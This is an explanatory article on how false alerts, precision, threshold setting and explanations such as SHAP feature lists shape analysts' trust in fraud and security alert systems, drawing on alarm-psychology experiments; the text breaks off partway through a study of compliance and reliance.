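# How false alerts and explanations shape trust in automated decision support

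## What alerts, explanations and trust are

Automated decision support is software that scores or sorts cases so that a person can decide what to do about them. Shops and banks use it on payments, security teams on emails and logins, and hospitals on patients' vital signs. When the system rates a case as suspicious enough for a person to check, it sends an alert. The person then decides whether the case is bad and how far to trust the system. That trust depends partly on the share of past alerts that proved false, the accuracy figures the person has heard, and any explanation that comes with the alert.

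### One payment from score to decision

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe how a large online merchant handles card payments. A machine-learning model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). It sends the rest, roughly 15%, to fraud analysts, along with some payments selected by its own rules regardless of score. A system's threshold is the score above which it raises an alert, here 500.

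In a hypothetical example, the model scores a $480 payment for a camera at 571, so the system raises an alert and holds the order. An analyst opens the alert and sees the billing and shipping addresses, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the card's history. Checking this data before acting on the alert is called cross-checking. The analyst can then approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time.

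This arrangement shows analysts an unrepresentative sample of the model's results. They rarely see payments at either end of the scale, where the results are clearest, so they judge the model almost entirely on difficult cases.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An alert on a fraudulent payment is a true positive, and an alert on a legitimate one is a false positive, or false alert. A fraud that passes without an alert is a false negative, and a legitimate payment that passes is a true negative. The same four labels apply to the analyst's final decision, with "declined" in place of "flagged". Suppose a smaller shop takes 10,000 payments in a week and its system flags 400 of them:

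| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 340 false positives |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 9,560 true negatives |

The base rate is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of frauds that the system flags, 60%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 60 in 400, or 15%; alarm researchers call it positive predictive value. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the system wrongly flags, 340 in 9,900, or about 3.4%. People often mistake this rate for the share of alerts that are false, which is 85% in this example. A vendor can therefore accurately quote a low false positive rate even when most of the alerts an analyst reviews are false.

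At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, about 15% of the payments in the review band were fraudulent. They call this a base rate because it is the analyst's starting point. It is also the precision of the alerts the system sends to people. The rate also shows that a score of 571 does not mean a 57% chance of fraud. A score is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that about 80% of the cases scored 80% are bad.

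Precision can be far higher in other systems. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, accounts that receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed in live use. In tests on past data, the system's recall was about 82%, but the tests covered only customers someone had reviewed, so they left out any mules nobody had examined. Most estimates of recall have this weakness, because a missed fraud may be discovered weeks later or never, whereas an analyst can identify a false alert by checking it.

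### What an explanation can be

An explanation of an alert is information about why the system flagged the case. The simplest kind is a rule, such as "more than five transfers to new payees within two days". If a rule triggered the alert, showing that rule gives the whole reason. A system can also show similar past cases, such as the five earlier payments most like the flagged one, with the verdict on each.

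Models that combine hundreds of inputs have no single rule to show, so designers often use a feature attribution, a list of the inputs ("features") that raised or lowered the score. The two main methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It measures how much the score changes when each feature becomes known, then averages this change over the possible orders of revealing the features. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's scores for similar cases. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can give somewhat different lists.

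On screen the two look alike. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed fraud analysts the six largest contributions for each payment, sorted by size and worded in plain language, with red for features that raised the score and green for those that lowered it. An invented SHAP list for the $480 camera, in that layout, might read:

| Feature | Contribution | Colour |
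|---|---|---|
| Shipping address: never used before | +118 | red |
| Distance from buyer's connection to billing address: 2,100 km | +94 | red |
| Payment attempts on this card in the past hour: 3 | +71 | red |
| Age of customer account: 4 years | −63 | green |
| Order value: $480, against a usual $90 | +38 | red |
| Device: seen on earlier orders | −29 | green |

If the average payment scores 320, the list has to account for 251 points. The new shipping address adds 118 of them, nearly half, the distant connection adds 94, and the repeated attempts add 71. The fourth line, shown in green, subtracts 63 points for four years as a customer. The unusually large order adds 38, and the familiar device subtracts 29. The six lines total 229 points. The other 22 come from features not shown on the screen; the model in the experiment had 111 features.

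Every line is about the score, and none establishes whether the payment is fraudulent. The red lines could come from a thief with a stolen card or from a loyal customer on holiday who mistyped the security code twice while sending a friend a present. The familiar device makes the customer the more likely explanation, unless the thief has taken over the customer's laptop. The list depends on the explanation method as well as the payment. Across their experiment, Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP's lists drew on 89 of the 111 features and LIME's on only 34.

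The last common form is a written summary. At OCBC, a language model receives the ten largest SHAP contributions and turns them into prose. One raw line read "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34", which Zhang and colleagues translate as a sudden spike in incoming money relative to the account's longer-term baseline. Analysts found the prose easier to use than the earlier charts, but the language model may introduce errors by misreporting the numbers it received.

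### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, gives the standard account of trust in machines. It draws on research on trust between people and trust in equipment, and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output when making a decision. A person's beliefs about the system shape their trust, which shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

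Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An analyst's memory of false alerts belongs under performance, and a feature attribution mostly gives information about process. Purpose matters when, for example, a bank uses a model built for card payments on transfers between accounts. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows changes in capability. An analyst whose trust hardly changes after the model gets much worse has poor resolution, even if that trust was about right on average.

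People can trust automation without relying on it. In one of Lee and See's examples, operators trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. Similarly, an analyst may trust a tool but skip it because opening it takes longer than judging the payment by eye.

In laboratory experiments, people readily rely on systems they don't trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet in the fifth conversation it still persuaded them 61% of the time. The fifth question was the one each student had felt least sure about, and nobody earned money for being right,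 so the figure is probably higher than it would be in professional work. In a later experiment, where the students started out confident and correct, a chatbot with the same record persuaded them 21% of the time. An interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), found that students relied on AI systems whose competence they doubted and made less use of human experts they trusted.

For anyone running an alert system, this means that a survey of analysts' trust cannot stand in for a record of what they do.

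### Compliance and reliance on silence

An alert system also gives people information when it raises no alert. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), separated two responses that an earlier experiment had suggested were distinct. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance on silence is treating a case as harmless because no alert came. At the merchant, much of the reliance on silence is built into the workflow, since most payments scoring under 500 never reach an analyst. It becomes a personal choice when an analyst looks through a customer's other orders and skips those without a flag.

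In theory, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on silence should depend on the share of unflagged cases that really are harmless. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested this with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, a stand-in for luggage screening. Before each grid, a red or green cue gave the system's verdict. The green cue's accuracy had no detectable effect on how people treated the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, people gave the green cue no measurable weight, although it was right 90% of the time. With 15 students in each condition, the study could have missed a small effect, and a green light is more conspicuous than real silence. If the pattern carries over to fraud work, frequent false alerts will also make analysts suspicious of payments that the system let through.

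Alarm researchers usually shorten "reliance on silence" to "reliance", but in research on AI advice, such as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), the same word means acting on what the system recommends. "False alerts reduced reliance" therefore means in an alarm paper that people took more precautions over unflagged cases, and in a paper on AI advice that they overruled the system more often.

### Why more trust is not always better

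Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of wrongly declining a payment and of approving a fraudulent one, using data and talks with the analysts. A wrong decline costs 0.8 times the payment's value, which combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. Approving a fraud costs three times the payment's value, which covers lost goods, surcharges and the further fraud that lax checks attract. For the camera order, a false decline would cost $384 and a missed fraud $1,440.

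If 100 alerts like this one include 15 real frauds, an analyst who ignores the alerts and approves everything loses $21,600, while one who obeys them and declines everything loses $32,640. Complete trust is therefore more expensive than none at 15% precision. Escalating all 100 avoids both losses but takes about 17 hours of senior analysts' time, at the ten minutes per case that the researchers assumed. At OCBC's 89% precision, with the same loss per mistake, ignoring every alert would cost $128,160 and obeying every alert would cost $4,224.

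An analyst who always accepts or always rejects the system's output ignores what they could learn by checking it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, distinguishes over-reliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means telling correct output from incorrect output and acting accordingly. Someone who accepts every verdict of a system that is right 89% of the time will also be right 89% of the time, but this is not appropriate reliance because they haven't distinguished the correct verdicts from the incorrect ones.

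People who respond to few alarms may still be paying attention to them. In *Nurses' reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit*, Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004) recorded nearly 17 alarms an hour from each monitor, and nurses treated the baby within a minute of about a tenth of them. But treatment was about twice as likely after heart-rate or oxygen alarms that lasted more than five seconds as at other times. The observers could not tell whether a nurse was responding to an alarm or making a routine visit, but the pattern is consistent with nurses not acting on brief alarms and taking longer ones into account.

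A reviewer who carefully chooses which verdicts to accept can agree with a system as often as a careless reviewer does, so an auditor needs cases where the right answer is already known. One way to get them is to plant errors. The auditor attaches a deliberately wrong system verdict to a case and checks whether the reviewer notices.

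## Estimating how many alerts will be false and setting the threshold

Before an analyst sees any alerts, the operator of an alert system can estimate how many will be false from the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. The operator can change the recall and the false positive rate by moving the threshold, but cannot change the base rate.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a payment company handles 100,000 payments a day and 500 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.5%. Its system has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, so it flags 400 of the 500 frauds and 1,990 of the 99,500 legitimate payments. Analysts receive 2,390 alerts, of which 400 are correct, a precision of 16.7%. About five in six alerts are false even though the false positive rate is only 2%.

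The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio. The ratio of true to false alerts equals the ratio of frauds to legitimate payments, times recall divided by the false positive rate. In the example, there is one fraud for every 199 legitimate payments, and the system flags frauds at 40 times the rate it flags legitimate payments, so there are 40 true alerts for every 199 false ones.

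Raising recall improves precision only slightly here. A system that caught all 500 frauds at the same false positive rate would reach only 20.1% precision. Halving the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 28.7%. To reach 50% at the same recall, false alerts would have to fall from 1,990 to 400, a false positive rate of about 0.4%. According to *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025), reaching a minimum precision α at base rate p requires recall of at least α(1 − p) ÷ ((1 − α)p) times the false positive rate. For 50% precision in the example, that multiple is 199.

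A model's precision in live use often differs from its precision in a test because the base rate is different. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a model with 50% precision on synthetic data in which 20% of the accounts were suspicious. The model caught 60% of the suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. The paper warns that precision would be lower in production. At a base rate of 0.5%, the formula gives a precision of 2% for the same model.

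Real base rates can be far lower. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, from central bank data. Banks accepted fraud claims on 0.0056% of Pix transfers in 2025. At that rate, a system with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate would raise about 450 alerts for each fraud it caught. Operators facing such base rates need a false positive rate well below 1%. The manuscript *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* used a public dataset of card payments, 0.172% of them fraudulent, and set thresholds to hold the false positive rate to 1%. Its four models caught roughly 80% of the frauds, and the best precision was 19%.

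### Three rules that give three thresholds

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. How quickly each rises depends on how well the model ranks payments. The table below shows the company's 100,000 payments sorted by score. The numbers are invented, but they match the example at 2,390 alerts. The table assumes that a review costs $5 of analyst time and that catching a fraud saves $200.

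| Rank by score | Frauds in this group | Alerts if the threshold is set here | Frauds flagged | Precision | Saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 260 | 52% | $49,500 |
| 501–1,000 | 75 (15%) | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% | $62,000 |
| 1,001–2,390 | 65 (4.7%) | 2,390 | 400 | 16.7% | $68,050 |
| 2,391–5,000 | 50 (1.9%) | 5,000 | 450 | 9% | $65,000 |
| 5,001–100,000 | 50 (0.05%) | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | −$400,000 |

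The company can set the threshold by cost, issuing an alert when the probability of fraud times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of a review. With these numbers, it should review any payment with more than a 2.5% chance of being fraudulent, because 2.5% of $200 is $5. This rule gives 2,390 alerts. Reviewing the payments ranked 1,001 to 2,390 costs $6,950 and saves $13,000, but reviewing the next 2,610 would cost $13,050 and save $10,000.

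The 2.5% cut-off applies to the least suspicious payment that still gets an alert, whereas precision is an average over all alerts, so a low cut-off can go with high precision if the model separates fraudulent from legitimate payments well. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, counted a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alert, which implies a cut-off of about 2%. The researchers tried every score in their validation data as a threshold and kept the one with the lowest total cost. That threshold produced 85 true positives, 34 false positives and 13 missed frauds, a precision of 71%. They describe the 50-to-1 ratio as an assumption for the experiment, and an operator would have to replace it with local estimates.

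The cost rule also requires calibrated probabilities, and its cut-off changes with the amount at stake. A review pays off only above a 25% chance of fraud if the avoidable loss is $20, but above a 0.25% chance if the loss is $2,000. An operator who follows the rule strictly will send analysts many large payments that are almost certainly legitimate.

The company could instead set the threshold by review capacity, with analysts checking the highest-ranked payments first until they run out of time. If the team can review 1,000 payments a day at 33.5% precision, it will find 335 frauds. A short list gave a similar gain in the card-payment data, where about 40% of the 100 highest-scoring payments were fraudulent. Capacity can also be the tightest limit on detection. If there are 500 frauds a day and the team can review only 300 payments, it can catch at most 300 of them, even with a perfect model.

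A daily total is too coarse a measure of review capacity when alerts expire. A Brazilian bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which the transfer goes through. In simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues, six analysts whose shifts followed the daily pattern of payments let 2% of alerts expire. With the same hours spread evenly over the day, 52% expired. With half the team, a fixed threshold let 77% of alerts expire, while one that rose as the queue grew let 12% expire.

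The halved team also caught less fraud under the fixed threshold than under the adjustable one. Halving the team cut the share of victims' money stopped at the original transfer from 56.5% to 24.4% under the fixed threshold, and from 51.6% to 40.2% under the adjustable one. Total losses with the halved team were still about equal under the two thresholds, partly because the simulated system could also stop stolen money when money mules passed it on. With the full team, the fixed threshold did better, helped by an extra rule that blocked the highest-scoring transfers without review. The percentages are less reliable than the general pattern because the simulation assumes that a review typically takes six minutes, and there is no public data on review times.

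A company can also set a minimum precision. At a minimum of 50%, it can flag only the first 500 payments, so it flags 140 fewer frauds than under the cost rule and saves $18,550 less a day. The loss can be much worse with a weaker model. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) chose thresholds for about 90% precision on synthetic transactions. One model reached 89% precision on the test data but caught only 3.3% of the laundering. Another had no false alerts but caught only 0.35%.

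The argument for a minimum precision is that people may stop responding when too many alerts are false. The cost rule itself gives no reason to set one. Critical-care physicians in one survey wanted a precision of at least 28.5%, according to Ratigan and colleagues. To combine all three rules, Ratigan and colleagues first discard thresholds that break the precision or capacity limit, then choose the remaining threshold with the lowest cost. Sometimes only one of the limits matters. With 500 frauds and a minimum precision of 50%, there can be at most 1,000 alerts, so a team that can review 1,000 payments cannot exceed its capacity.

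### What the cost rule assumes about analysts

The savings in the table are correct only if analysts recognise every fraud they review and approve every legitimate payment. Suppose they do this with 1,000 alerts, but with 2,390 they grow less careful and miss 31 of the 400 frauds. The longer queue then saves $61,850, less than the shorter one. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that designers usually set thresholds low because they assume misses are worse than false alerts. The resulting false alerts can lead people to ignore the system, which undoes some of the gain from the lower threshold.

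Analysts make mistakes even when they are paying full attention. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that a reviewer stops 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorises the payment, and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate transfers. These are guesses, but they are more plausible than assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. If all the frauds in the example were scams of this kind, a review would be worth its $5 cost only when the chance of fraud was above 4.5%. The payments ranked 1,001 to 2,390, with 4.7% fraud, would barely qualify, because reviewing them would save $7,150 and cost $6,950. Analysts would also refuse about 40 legitimate payments in that group, and if each refusal cost just over $5, the $200 gain would become a loss.

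A more realistic rule therefore multiplies the avoidable loss by the chance that the analyst will recognise the fraud, and adds the expected cost of wrong refusals to the cost of review. The chance of recognition and the expected cost of wrong refusals can both change with the number of false alerts, so the operator has to measure analysts' performance at the threshold being considered.

### Late reports and wrong labels

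Once the system is running, the operator can measure precision directly. The result depends on when the operator counts and who decides which alerts were correct.

Fraud reports can arrive long after the payment. Zeimarani and colleagues used central bank statistics to model when victims report fraud. In their model, 35% of reports come quickly, with a median delay of 20 minutes, and the rest have a median delay of five days. Brazilian customers have 80 days to contest a transfer. Suppose the analysts in the running example recognise 300 of the 400 flagged frauds at once and approve the other 100, whose victims complain later. Precision will appear to be 12.6% on the day and 16.7% once all the complaints are in. An operator who compares this week's alerts with last quarter's will therefore see a false decline in precision. The comparison is fair only if complaints have had the same time to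 arrive for both sets of alerts.

Refused payments have the opposite problem, because a payment that never goes through cannot lead to a fraud report. If an analyst refuses a legitimate payment and the customer gives up, the false alert may stay recorded as correct indefinitely.

When the analyst's verdict serves as the label, analysts' errors can push measured precision far above or below the true figure. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that experienced human analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alerts. Fraud analysts with those error rates would label as fraud 340 to 360 of the 400 real frauds in the example and roughly 400 to 600 legitimate payments. Measured precision would then be between 31% and 40%, roughly twice the true figure. With the reviewers that Zeimarani and colleagues assumed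 for scams, who miss more fraud but rarely refuse a legitimate payment, measured precision would be about 12%.

The outcome used to judge alerts can matter as much as the analyst's accuracy. Pix customers contested 0.030% of transfers in 2025, more than five times the share on which banks accepted a claim. A system would appear to have many more true positives if it were tested against contested transfers rather than accepted claims. In money-laundering work, operators may count an alert as correct when it leads to a suspicious activity report, which a bank files with the authorities. According to Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, written by an attorney, many such reports described conduct that was unusual but lawful. A filed report shows that the bank had a suspicion, which is weaker evidence than a conviction or a confirmed loss.

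### When a correct detection counts as a false positive

Some alerts correctly detect the activity the system was built to find, but that activity turns out to be legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied this problem in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks for attacks. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In the survey, one respondent put the share of real threats at one alert in 100 and another at 50 in 200.

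When the researchers asked what analysts meant by "false positive", they found that the term covered two kinds of alert. In a false alarm, no security event has taken place. In what one interviewee called a benign trigger, the detection rule has matched correctly, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of the Java programming platform works as intended at a company that knowingly keeps old versions, but it produces many alerts that nobody will act on. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the supposed 99%, so the figure was a poor measure of how well the detection technology worked.

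Fixing a false alarm requires a better detection rule, while fixing a benign trigger requires information about the organisation, such as a list of machines that are allowed to run old software. Some cases are hard to classify. One interviewee had a customer who sold folding tables called "drop tables", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule had matched the exact words it was written to detect, but there was no attack, and the interviewee blamed the rule.

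A fraud rule may flag a purchase made on a new device and sent to a new address when the customer has just moved house. A fraud team will normally call that a false positive because the payment wasn't fraudulent, but an engineer checking the rule might call it a correct match because the device and address were both new.

Yang, Chen and colleagues later measured how much precision depends on which alerts count as true. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, they analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. They linked 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks and at least 27% to failed ones. Another 49% were benign triggers, which are correct matches on activity that was not an attack. Precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, about 27% if failed attacks count too, and about 76% if every correct match counts.

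The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so it probably attracts more failed attacks than a company's would. Some of the alerts also went to an automatic blocking system without reaching an analyst. But the gap between 0.01% and 76% is too large for these differences to explain, since all three figures describe the same alerts. The network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, so a large number of alerts does not guarantee good recall.

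### Precision figures from 2025 and 2026

*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a set of case studies from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, reports that one global bank cut false positives by 60%. It does not give the number before the change, so the resulting precision is unclear. If true alerts stayed the same, a 60% cut would raise precision from 16.7% to 33.4% in the running example, but only from 1% to 2.5% at a bank where 99% of alerts were false.

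Another case in the HKMA report shows how the estimated share of false alerts depends on which outcome is used as the label. A bank's machine-learning model gave a high-risk rating to customers whom the older rules had rated medium. The bank escalated 70% of these customers for investigation and closed the accounts of 40% over concerns about financial crime. The model's high-risk ratings were therefore correct for 70% of the customers if escalation is the label and 40% if account closure is, although neither outcome proves that a customer committed a crime.

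Research papers, including two on security, give more usable figures. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches for threats in companies' use of AI agents, and *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluates a Microsoft product that looks for attack activity other tools have missed. The table lists their figures alongside those from finance.

| Source and setting | Precision | What counts as a false positive |
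|---|---|---|
| *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*: industry estimates for rule-based money-laundering and trading alerts | Under 5% | An alert that leads to no genuine finding after review |
| Zeimarani and colleagues: simulated instant payments | 6.3% | Any transfer that is not a victim's payment to a fraudster |
| Zhang and colleagues: money-mule alerts at OCBC | 61% with the old rules, over 89% with the new system | An alert that analysts did not confirm |
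| *ADR*: sessions sent to a company's human reviewers | 34%, or 51% with harmless true detections | A session that analysts labelled a false positive, including complex but harmless work |
| *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*: 1,088 alerts at 208 organisations | 80.1% | An alert that the customer graded as false |

The 6.3% for instant payments would be higher if alerts about mules counted as correct. When a mule forwards stolen money and the system flags the transfer, Zeimarani and colleagues count the alert as false because the sender is not the victim, though a bank trying to find mules would find it useful. Fraud is also so rare in the simulation that, even at 6.3%, a flagged transfer is about 1,100 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random.

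In the *ADR* deployment, the difference between 34% and 51% comes from alerts that were true but not malicious. Alahmadi and colleagues describe such alerts as benign triggers. Most came from the company's own security testers, who imitate attackers as part of their job. The false positives came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as an AI agent analysing many files of code.

The Microsoft figure is an average over the alerts that customers chose to grade, which may differ from those they left ungraded. The product also examines incidents already under investigation, where real attacks are presumably much more common than in ordinary network traffic. By the precision formula, the same recall and false positive rate would give far lower precision on unfiltered traffic. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about an attacker's first entry, when evidence is scarce and an unusual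 but legitimate login can look the same as one made with a stolen password.

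## Predicting how analysts respond to false alerts

Experiments on alarms show that after many false alerts, people tend to respond more slowly or less often, even to true ones. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. Its strength depends on precision, whether people can check an alert before acting, and how busy they are. The cost rule doesn't account for this effect, because it assumes that analysts handle each alert equally well however many of the others are false.

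### Probability matching and extreme responding

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two influential experiments from 1995. In one, Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were true, but slowly when only 25% were. In the other, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used alerts that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to alerts at roughly the rate that alerts were true, a pattern known as probability matching. About 10% used extreme responding, acting on nearly every alert when 75% were true and almost none when 25% were.

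Matching the share of alerts acted on to the share that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose 30% of alerts are true and a person acts on 30% of them at random. They will correctly act on 9% of all alerts (30% of 30%) and correctly ignore 49% (70% of 70%), so they will be right 58% of the time. Ignoring every alert would make them right 70% of the time. If missing a true alert does much more harm than acting on a false one, acting on every alert may be best. Matching can't beat the better of these two strategies, because the same response is best for every alert when they all look alike.

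Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of precision in four experiments with 256 students, who played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light to indicate a good product or a red one to indicate a faulty product. The students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

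The system always had 80% recall and a 40% false positive rate. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81% to create five groups with precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each student practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's true record, so not knowing the precision cannot explain much of their later behaviour.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alert, shown as a red light, was correct. They ended up acting on about 16% of alerts at 10% precision and on nearly all at 70% and 90%, with a sharp rise between 50% and 70%. At the lower levels, students used different strategies that together produced averages resembling probability matching, which means acting on the same share of alerts as are correct. Of the 35 students who worked at 50% precision or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alerts, 16 used a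 mixed strategy of acting on some and ignoring others, and three acted on nearly all. Most groups of students with a mixed strategy acted on more alerts than matching would predict, for example 66% at 50% precision.

A team's average response rate can be a poor predictor of how any one analyst will respond. A team that acts on half its alerts may consist of analysts who each act on half, or of some who act on every alert and others who act on none.

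### When people can check before acting

The first experiment is a poor model of a fraud analyst's job, because an analyst can usually look at the payment's details before deciding. In the other three, Manzey and colleagues let students open a display that showed whether the container was really faulty. The table gives the most common response to a red light in each experiment.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alert | 10% precision | 30% and 50% | 70% | 90% |
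|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No checking possible | Ignore | Mixed | Act | Act |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| 4, with an extra task | 60 | About 8 seconds | Ignore | Check | Act | Act |

Letting students check alerts almost eliminated the cry wolf effect in the second experiment. Students at 10% precision kept checking nearly all alerts, and none ignored more than 90% of them. The researchers had expected this group to ignore most alerts, and had expected students to check most at 50% precision, where an alert is most uncertain. Students at 10% precision made the right decision about red lights 98% of the time, compared with 87% for students at 90% precision, many of whom acted without checking.

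Checking took time from the students' other task, completing chemical orders. They completed about 61 orders when precision was 50% or less, compared with 75 when they couldn't check. They were less willing to risk a miss than a needless rework. At 90% precision, most accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container, but at 10% precision, few accepted the same chance of passing a faulty one, even though either mistake lost them two points.

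In these experiments, making each check take nearly twice as long reduced checking only slightly, although 14 seconds is still short for a fraud check. Adding a third task reduced checking more. Students at 10% precision then ignored most alerts, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

The experiments probably make checking look better than it would in a fraud team. A check always gave the right answer, whereas an analyst can study a payment for ten minutes and still be wrong. The sessions were also short, and students who keep checking alerts for 13 minutes when 90% are false may not do so for a year.

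Later experiments tracked how people's strategies changed with practice. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 rounds of a drone surveillance game. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an automatic aid, whose alerts were correct 70% of the time, warned of people in a set of photographs. They could switch screens to check the photographs, but then they couldn't see the circle. They acted on 29% of alerts without checking in the first 25 rounds and on 54% in the last 25. By then, 16 students acted on more than 90% of alerts without checking and 15 did so on fewer than 10%, so few students were close to the average. The second group includes both students who checked almost everything and students who ignored the aid.

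Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, repeated the game with 125 people at five levels of precision and recorded checking and ignoring separately. The lowest level, 18%, is close to the 16.7% in the running example. Over the session, the share of alerts that people in that group ignored without checking rose from 8% to 36%, while the share they checked fell only from 66% to 59%. Individual habits again varied widely. In the last 25 rounds, ten of the 25 people checked more than 90% of alerts and six ignored more than 90%.

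Most of the ten were probably checking more than was worthwhile. Each check lost them an average of 3.97 points on the joystick task, and a correct decision about a threat earned up to 5. Checking is better than ignoring an alert only if precision is above 79.4% (3.97 ÷ 5), because it gains points only when the alert is true. Checking is better than acting without a check only if precision is below 20.6%, because it then gains points only when the alert is false. No level of precision meets both conditions, so the best strategy was to never check, and to act on every alert when precision was above 50% and ignore every alert when it was below.

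The costs are very different in fraud work. With the 2.5% cut-off from the running example, an analyst who ignores alerts at 16.7% precision makes an expensive mistake, unless they don't have time to check them all.

Schuler also combined results from 22 earlier studies in which people did two tasks at once. As precision rose, people checked fewer alerts and acted on more without checking. The trend lines for the two responses crossed at about 70% precision, and checking was more common below that. This figure is a rough guide because only three of the studies provided data on checking alerts.

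### Why false alerts can do more damage than misses

In theory, false alerts should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. A person whose system often misses problems would keep checking the underlying data when there is no alert, which takes attention from other work, but would still respond promptly to alerts.

Some results from Manzey and colleagues fit this prediction. Without the option to check, students in three groups treated almost all green lights as safe, although precision ranged from 10% to 50% across groups. Between 86% and 98% of their green lights were correct. When students could check, they checked almost no green lights if 98% were correct, but about 40% if more misses lowered that figure to 93%. With the extra task, the same change raised checking only to about 9%. However, precision and green-light accuracy changed together in these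 experiments, so the results are a weak test of whether one kind of error affects both responses.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran a more direct test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of 80 rounds. One group had no alerts and another had a perfect alert system. A third group's system caught every failure but also raised 32 false alerts, giving it 56% precision. The fourth group's system raised no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

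The misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone system followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect one, presumably because they were watching the gauge. They responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect system.

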